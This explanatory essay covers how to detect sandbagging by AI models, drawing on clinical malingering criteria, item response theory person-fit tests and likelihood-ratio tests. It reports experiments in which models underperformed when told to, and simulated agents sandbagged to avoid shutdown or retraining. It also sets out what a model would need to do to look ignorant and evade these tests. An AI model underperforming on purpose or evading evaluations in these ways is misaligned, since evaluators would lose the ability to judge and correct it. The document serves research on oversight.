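Specialists disagree about how many failed tests should make a result invalid. When Bilder and colleagues compared several models and sets of patient data, treating two failures out of seven as invalid gave false-alarm rates between 11% and 18%. The 2021 panel still supports a threshold of two when a person takes up to seven or nine tests, and it cites two of the studies that Bilder and colleagues had criticised. Bilder and colleagues advise relying on data about the particular combination of tests, from people similar to the one being tested. That seems safer for AI models too, since no one has measured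 how strongly tests for sandbagging are correlated.

### From an invalid score to malingering

A failed validity test suggests that a score doesn't reflect the person's ability. To conclude that the person is malingering, a clinician must also show that they are feigning or exaggerating on purpose, for some external reward. Sherman, Slick and Iverson (2020), in *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment*, describe the criteria that the same three psychologists published in 1999, which became the most widely used in the field. Those criteria required a substantial incentive, such as compensation or escape from military service, and defined three levels of certainty:

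- Malingering is definite if there is clear and compelling evidence of deliberate exaggeration or fabrication. Researchers often use a score significantly below chance as the standard.
- It is probable if the evidence is strongly suggestive, as when someone fails several validity tests.
- It is possible if the evidence is only suggestive, or if it is stronger but the clinician can't rule out a psychiatric, neurological or developmental cause.

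People's reports of their own symptoms could support a finding of malingering but could not establish it alone. The 2020 revision simplifies the categories, covers feigned pain and psychiatric symptoms as well as memory problems, and defines more clearly what rules out malingering.

The levels apply fairly well to AI models. The closest match to a definite case of withholding would be a score far below chance on questions that the model normally gets right. A case would be probable if the model failed several different tests when a high score had consequences, and merely possible if failed retrieval or ordinary caution could still explain the results.

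The requirement for an incentive is harder to apply to AI models. An insurance claim gives almost anyone a reason to exaggerate, but a warning about the consequences of high scores matters only to a model that believes it and acts on it. Kimi K2.6, for example, sandbagged much more often after it was trained to believe the consequences were real.

### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

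Some evidence of invalid performance can come from the pattern of answers within one test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such patterns using a standard method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the version they used, the probability of passing a question is

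P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is one half.

If a test-taker with an ability of 0 answers two questions with a discrimination of 1.5, they have a 95% chance of passing an easy one with a difficulty of −2 and a 5% chance of passing a hard one with a difficulty of 2. The probability of passing only the easy question is about 91%, and the probability of passing only the hard one is about 0.2%. Both results give a score of one out of two, but the second is about 400 times less likely.

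Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a whole set of answers is for someone of the estimated ability. The one used here, l_z, starts from the sum of the log probabilities of the observed answers:

l = Σ ln P(observed answer).

Subtracting the expected value of *l* and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z. A strongly negative value means the test-taker failed too many easy questions and passed too many hard ones. In people, this can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

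Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the method to the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For the sandbagging experiment, they used 196 requests from HarmBench, which a model passes by refusing to help with something harmful. They told models they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The instruction applied to every request, to the model's weakest category of harm, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase.

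An auditor flagged a run if its l_z was lower than the l_z of 90% of the 171 models tested normally, which set the false-alarm rate at 10%.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 |
| Requests with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 |
| Every request | 11 of 31 |

For the two selective forms, the test caught at least 80% of runs under each of three wordings of the instruction. It largely missed uniform caution, because a model that is equally cautious about everything gives the pattern of answers expected from a more cautious model. However, when the wording gave the model an incentive, the test flagged seven of ten uniform runs. All these rates are rough because each combination had only 10 or 11 runs.

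The experiment made models look safer than they normally are, but it did not make them hide a skill by failing questions they could answer. The same statistic might catch a model that fails easy chemistry questions while passing hard ones, but this study didn't test that. An honest model with patchy knowledge could produce the same pattern, for instance because it can't retrieve some well-known facts when asked about them in reverse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that models trained to sandbag may be harder to catch than models instructed to.

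### Comparing two explanations directly

Person-fit shows that a set of answers is unusual, but it doesn't identify a better explanation. A likelihood-ratio test compares two specific explanations. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) tried one on simulated agents facing a bandit problem, a repeated choice between actions with random payoffs, like choosing between slot machines.

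In their simulation, an agent goes through 50 rounds of safety testing and chooses one of five actions in each. Every action earns between 0 and 90 points according to how dangerous the result is, and the agent's goal is to earn points. If its running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut the agent down or retrain it. If the total stays below the threshold, they release the agent, which can then earn points freely for a set number of rounds.

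An agent that plans perfectly will sandbag to keep its total score below a threshold. Its preferred action, the dangerous one, scores 78.4 points on average, and its safest scores 2.4. With a threshold of 1,000 points, it takes the dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten rounds and then mixes in safer ones.

To tell this agent from an incompetent one that always takes the safest action, Dyer and colleagues compute

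ratio = P(scores | incompetence) / P(scores | sandbagging).

The test assumes that the agent is sandbagging unless the ratio is high enough, so evidence is needed to conclude that the agent is harmless. Person-fit instead assumes that a model is honest until its answers look strange.

For example, the safest action scores 0 points 95% of the time. If the incompetent agent used that action and a sandbagger used one that scores 0 only 30% of the time, five zeros in a row would be (0.95/0.30)⁵ ≈ 318 times as likely from the incompetent agent. If the sandbagger also used the safest action, the ratio would be 1.

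Simulations with 10,000 runs for each explanation and setting showed the same contrast. With a threshold of 500 points, the test separated the two agents almost perfectly. With a threshold of 100, which allows only one extremely dangerous response, the test became almost useless as the promised period of freedom grew. The sandbagger then had good reason to choose the safest action nearly all the time, as the incompetent agent did.

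A better statistic would not solve this problem, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that when both explanations give exact probabilities, no other test clears more incompetent agents for the same risk of clearing a sandbagger. Dyer and colleagues instead suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the threshold is or how much freedom it would gain. Their test also depends on knowing exactly how a sandbagger would behave, and they acknowledge that a capable agent might anticipate the test and sandbag differently.

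### What a flag is worth

How much a flag should worry a tester depends on how common sandbagging is. Suppose that 5% of models sandbag, and that a test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of honest models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model is sandbagging is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%.

Most flagged models would therefore be honest, because honest models are so much more common. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the model, the probability rises to 77%. Here are the numbers for 1,000 models.

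| Models | Sandbagging | Honest | Share sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by one test | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Flagged by two tests with shared errors | 32 | 38 | 46% |

The last row assumes that an honest model wrongly flagged by one test has a 40% rather than 10% chance of being flagged by the other. If the second test always repeated the first test's errors, the share would stay at 30%.

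Tests on the same model often share errors, because one harmless quirk can affect several of them. For example, the model fine-tuned on medical questions lost most of its trivia answers only because of their form. Multiple-choice questions, brief training and a probe would probably all have shown that it had stored the facts, but none would be evidence that it was hiding them. Running the same test a hundred times doesn't help either, since it only measures the same quirk more precisely.

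The 5% is only an assumption, because no one knows how many models sandbag. In *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, Darzi, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies of people with an incentive to exaggerate, such as an insurance claim, and found much higher rates, from 17% to 67%. If 40% of models sandbagged, a model flagged once by the test above would be 84% likely to be sandbagging. But the human figures also depend on the criteria used. Darzi and colleagues found no single accepted standard for identifying exaggeration, and 28 of the 46 groups of patients they reviewed had been classified by the 1999 criteria.

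### When the answers match those of an ignorant model

The failure of the likelihood-ratio test at strict thresholds points to a general limit. However many questions a tester asks, the answers can change the odds between withholding and ignorance only through this ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(answers | withholding) / P(answers | ignorance).

If a withholding model gives every possible set of answers with the same probability as an ignorant model would, the ratio of the two probabilities is always 1, and the answers don't change the odds that the model is withholding rather than ignorant. In that case, asking more questions, using better statistics or combining behavioural tests can't tell the two apart.

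Few models are likely to reach this limit on purpose. To do so, a model would have to know which mistakes an ignorant model makes and make them consistently across rewordings and languages. It would also have to score at chance when asked for the least likely answer, and react to cues and rewards as an ignorant model would. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't even hit a requested score in the experiments by Gan and colleagues. But a model can come close without planning if someone trains it to imitate a weaker one, as happened with Cedar in the auditing game.

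The argument applies only to the answers a tester sees. A model that seems ignorant in every test may still reveal its knowledge in ordinary use, where it sees no reason to hide it. Clinicians also look beyond tests, comparing the results with medical records and with how people behave when they don't think anyone is watching. According to Sweet and colleagues, such evidence can sometimes justify a finding of malingering even if the person passed every validity test.

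### What can break the tie

If a model's answers look the same either way, testers need other evidence, and each source of evidence requires an additional assumption.

Hidden states can show that a model recognises an answer it never gives. A tester who relies on them must assume that the signal reflects recognition of the right answer, not just a plausible one. The tester must also assume that a signal learned from honest answers still indicates the same thing when the model is withholding, and that no one has trained the model to remove the signal, as Dingeto did.

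Evaluators can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself or with a record of its past results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 questions and compared it with an earlier estimate. Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69, on a scale where most models should fall between −2 and 2. The comparison flagged 84% of the runs with uniform caution. Accepting a flag from either this comparison or person-fit caught 94–97% of all the extra-cautious runs, but it will also produce more false alarms.

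This approach assumes that the earlier results were honest and that nothing else explains the change. A developer might have used unlearning to remove the knowledge, or further training might have damaged it. The model may also have changed while keeping the same name. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one model through an online service, its results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. They would have expected about 2% from ordinary variation.

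Brief training can reveal an ability that never shows in a model's answers. To conclude that the model already had the ability, we have to assume that the examples didn't teach it, that the comparison models learn at a similar rate, and that the model can't resist the training.

These assumptions can fail for different reasons, so agreement between the sources is stronger evidence than several results from one source. If a model's hidden states favour the right answers, its earlier version gave those answers, and training on unrelated facts brings them back, the model could be ignorant of them only through three separate coincidences. These results still do not prove that the model is withholding the answers deliberately, because safety training that made it too cautious would produce the same results.

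### Models as experimental subjects

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that models have an advantage over people in experiments because researchers can copy them exactly. A tester can warn one of two copies about high scores, ask both the same questions, and attribute any consistent difference to the warning. The comparison needs repeated runs because identical copies can answer the same question differently. Starting a new conversation removes everything the model has read during a test, unless it has saved memory.

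Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also record every hidden state and change it to see what happens, which clinicians cannot do with patients.

But models' training data also includes a lot about the tests people give them. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a study in which GPT-4 scored as anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and as less anxious after reading a relaxation exercise. They asked three models from other developers to predict what a person would score after reading the same texts. The predictions matched the direction and size of both changes, so GPT-4 may just have been continuing the text in a predictable way.

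A model that fails a test after a warning might be imitating stories about deceptive AI. If it answers correctly without the warning, the comparison still shows that it could produce the answers, but not whether it was pursuing a goal of its own when it failed.

The biggest disadvantage is the lack of established norms for honest performance. Clinicians set the pass mark of a validity test by giving the test to people who have real impairments and no reason to exaggerate. For AI models, researchers usually have to assume that the comparison group is honest. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their 10% false-alarm rate using 171 models tested without the special instruction.

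Removing suspicious models from the comparison group can distort the estimate of how often honest models fail a test. Bilder and colleagues criticise a study that left patients out of its honest group if they had failed two or more validity tests, and then used that group to measure how often honest people fail other such tests. The exclusion probably made false alarms look rarer than they are.

Testers also lack confirmed cases of models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Researchers have tried most detection methods on models instructed or trained to underperform, much as early studies of malingering used healthy volunteers told to fake an injury. Sweet and colleagues accept the volunteer studies as a first step, but want researchers to check the results on people with real incentives to exaggerate.

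Norms for models would also go out of date quickly. A pass mark based on last year's models may not suit a new one that is more capable or learns faster from a single example. Publishing a test is also a problem because later models may train on its questions and on papers explaining how it works. Sweet and colleagues consider test security one of the most critical issues in their field, because a validity test works only on people who don't know what it is for.
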